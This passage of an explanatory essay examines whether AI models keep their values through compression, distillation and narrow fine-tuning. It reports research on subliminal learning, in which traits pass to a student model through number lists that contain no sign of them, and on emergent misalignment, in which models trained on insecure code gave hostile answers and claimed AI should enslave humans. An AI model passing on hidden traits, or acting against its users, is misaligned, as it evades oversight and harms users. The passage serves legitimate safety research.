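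Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that two models are equivalent, since a small enough test will never find one. Singh proposes that developers state in advance how large a difference in accuracy they would accept and then calculate how many questions they need:

```
questions needed  =  (2.49 / m)² × d

m = largest acceptable difference in accuracy
d = share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right
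```

The 2.49 comes from the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring two models equivalent and an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence when their true accuracies are the same. For the maths problems, d was about 0.177, so with an acceptable difference of 2 points the formula gives roughly 2,730 questions, almost three times as many as the experiment used. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh checked came with an acceptable difference stated in advance.

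Passing this test would show only that two models have similar accuracy. Two models that each agree with people on 90 percent of yes-or-no moral questions can still disagree with each other on 20 percent. A company could compress its model and find that it matched human judgements as often as before, even though it now made different mistakes about different people.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests compression more strictly. It compares each answer from a compressed version of a small decision-making model with the uncompressed version's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It also reruns the uncompressed model with the questions grouped and ordered differently, to see how many answers change without compression. This is closer to what a compiler researcher would ask for, but it covers only the questions in the test.

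### Can anyone prove that two networks are equivalent?

For small networks, a proof can cover every input in a given range. This is a form of translation validation, with the original network as the source and the compressed one as the target. A network that does a fixed amount of calculation always stops, so the obstacle is the number of cases rather than the halting problem.

A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons output 0, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic, and a solver can find the largest difference between the two networks. But 300 neurons have 2^300 patterns of zeros, or about 10^90. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

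It helps to follow the difference between the networks instead of analysing each one separately. Suppose a compressed neuron uses 1 in place of 1.03:

```
original:     f(x) = max(0, 1.03x)
compressed:   g(x) = max(0, x)
inputs:       x from −1 to 1
```

The output of f ranges from 0 to 1.03 and the output of g from 0 to 1, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 1.03. But both neurons give 0 when x is negative, and they differ by 0.03x when x is positive, so the true difference is never more than 0.03. A checker can carry this smaller figure forward to the next layer.

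If a proof shows that compressing a network changes no final score by more than ε, the network's top choice can change only if the original top two scores were within 2ε of each other. With scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and an ε of 0.1, the first option must stay ahead because the gap of 0.5 is larger than 0.2.

Researchers have used such methods on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and on handwritten-digit recognition networks with a few thousand neurons. Some of the proofs cover only a small range of inputs, such as images that differ slightly from a given one. Language models have billions of parameters and accept an enormous number of possible texts, so a similar proof for a language model would be a far larger task.

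Even a complete proof of equivalence would not show whether the original network had the right values. If it undervalued honesty, an equivalent network would too. Comparing a network with a person would require a formula for the person's judgement about every input, and nobody has one. Equivalence checking could preserve values through later changes to a network, as CompCert's later passes preserve what its earlier ones produce, but transferring the values from a person to the first network would still depend on fitting examples.

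### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Developers also copy abilities from one model to another by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up traits that the outputs didn't seem to contain, and called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model.

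A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers, a and b, which both start at 0:

```
number answer  =  a + b
love of cats   =  a
```

When the teacher comes to love cats, its a rises to 1, which also raises its number answer, a + b, to 1. The student is then trained to give the same number. Ordinary training adjusts a and b equally, so both end up at ½. The student now gives the right number and has half the teacher's love of cats, although its training data never mentioned cats. A student with a different design might calculate its number from c and d, and its love of cats from e. It could learn to give the same number without changing e.

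Subliminal learning is much less consistent in real networks. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in open models depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

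The effect also depended on the opening instructions, or system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. After training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to as much as 50.4 percent when the test used the same prompt. When the test used no system prompt, the rate never rose above about 13 percent. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, it reached 97.9 percent. Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case, because they could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's team had found the effect most reliably. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes those models.

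Subliminal learning is a problem for anyone who wants to check a transfer by reading the data. The filtered data contained only numbers and punctuation, so a reader looking for cats or wolves would have found none. Subliminal learning also gives little reason to hope that an AI will pick up people's unspoken values from their answers, because the effect depends on a shared starting network, which a person and an AI don't have.

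### Does narrow training stay narrow?

Developers may not be able to correct one of a network's values without disturbing the others, because the network may not store them in separate parts. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, gave the first clear evidence of this problem, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) expanded on it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

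The control experiments give more evidence about modularity. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Since the insecure code was identical, its effect on the model's other behaviour must have depended on the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answer seems to express. On that view, the model learned something closer to "act against the user" than "leave out the security check".

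This looks like a failure of compositionality, though in training rather than in the meaning of a finished program. The effect of a training example depends on what accompanies it and on what the model has already learned, so developers can't test each example separately and add up the results.

The size of the effect is less certain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original team picked its eight main questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and comparing it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once.

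They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. If this holds generally, learning to write insecure code is at least partly separable from becoming misaligned.

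Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping training early would be a simple solution, because a smaller Qwen model's coding kept improving after its misalignment began. The two results may differ because of the models, the training settings or how much of the skill each team was willing to give up. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe when they found no statistically significant difference between it and the matching model trained on secure code. As with compressed models, that does not prove there was no difference.

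Researchers disagree about why training a model on insecure code leads to hostile answers. One explanation is that models have a general internal feature for bad behaviour, and narrow training strengthens it. Betley and colleagues cite several studies in support, including one that found a "toxic persona" feature, which became active on questions unrelated to code.

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the spread depends more on the training data. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training examples in the model's internal representations before the narrow training. The closer a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each network where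 the correlation was strongest, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict its alignment scores afterwards.

Li and colleagues then rewrote the training data in a different format while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into computer code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also tested whether different kinds of narrow training push a model in the same internal direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

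A network's values therefore seem more complicated than either a single switch between good and evil or a set of separate values. The parts of the network that affect its values overlap, and the overlap depends partly on features with no moral significance, such as whether the text looks like code. Someone changing one value could use distance from the training data to guess where side effects are most likely, but would still have to check elsewhere.

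According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers found that a small amount of further training on harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow field. That would suggest that good behaviour can spread as well as bad. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that rapid recoveries like this largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but it too was very sensitive to superficial features of the data.

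An overall misalignment rate can hide what a repair has changed, much as accuracy hides flips. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways, and introduces a test that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. A repair could make a model less hostile but more deceptive without changing its overall rate. The test should detect this, but it could miss a change in a value outside the eight kinds.
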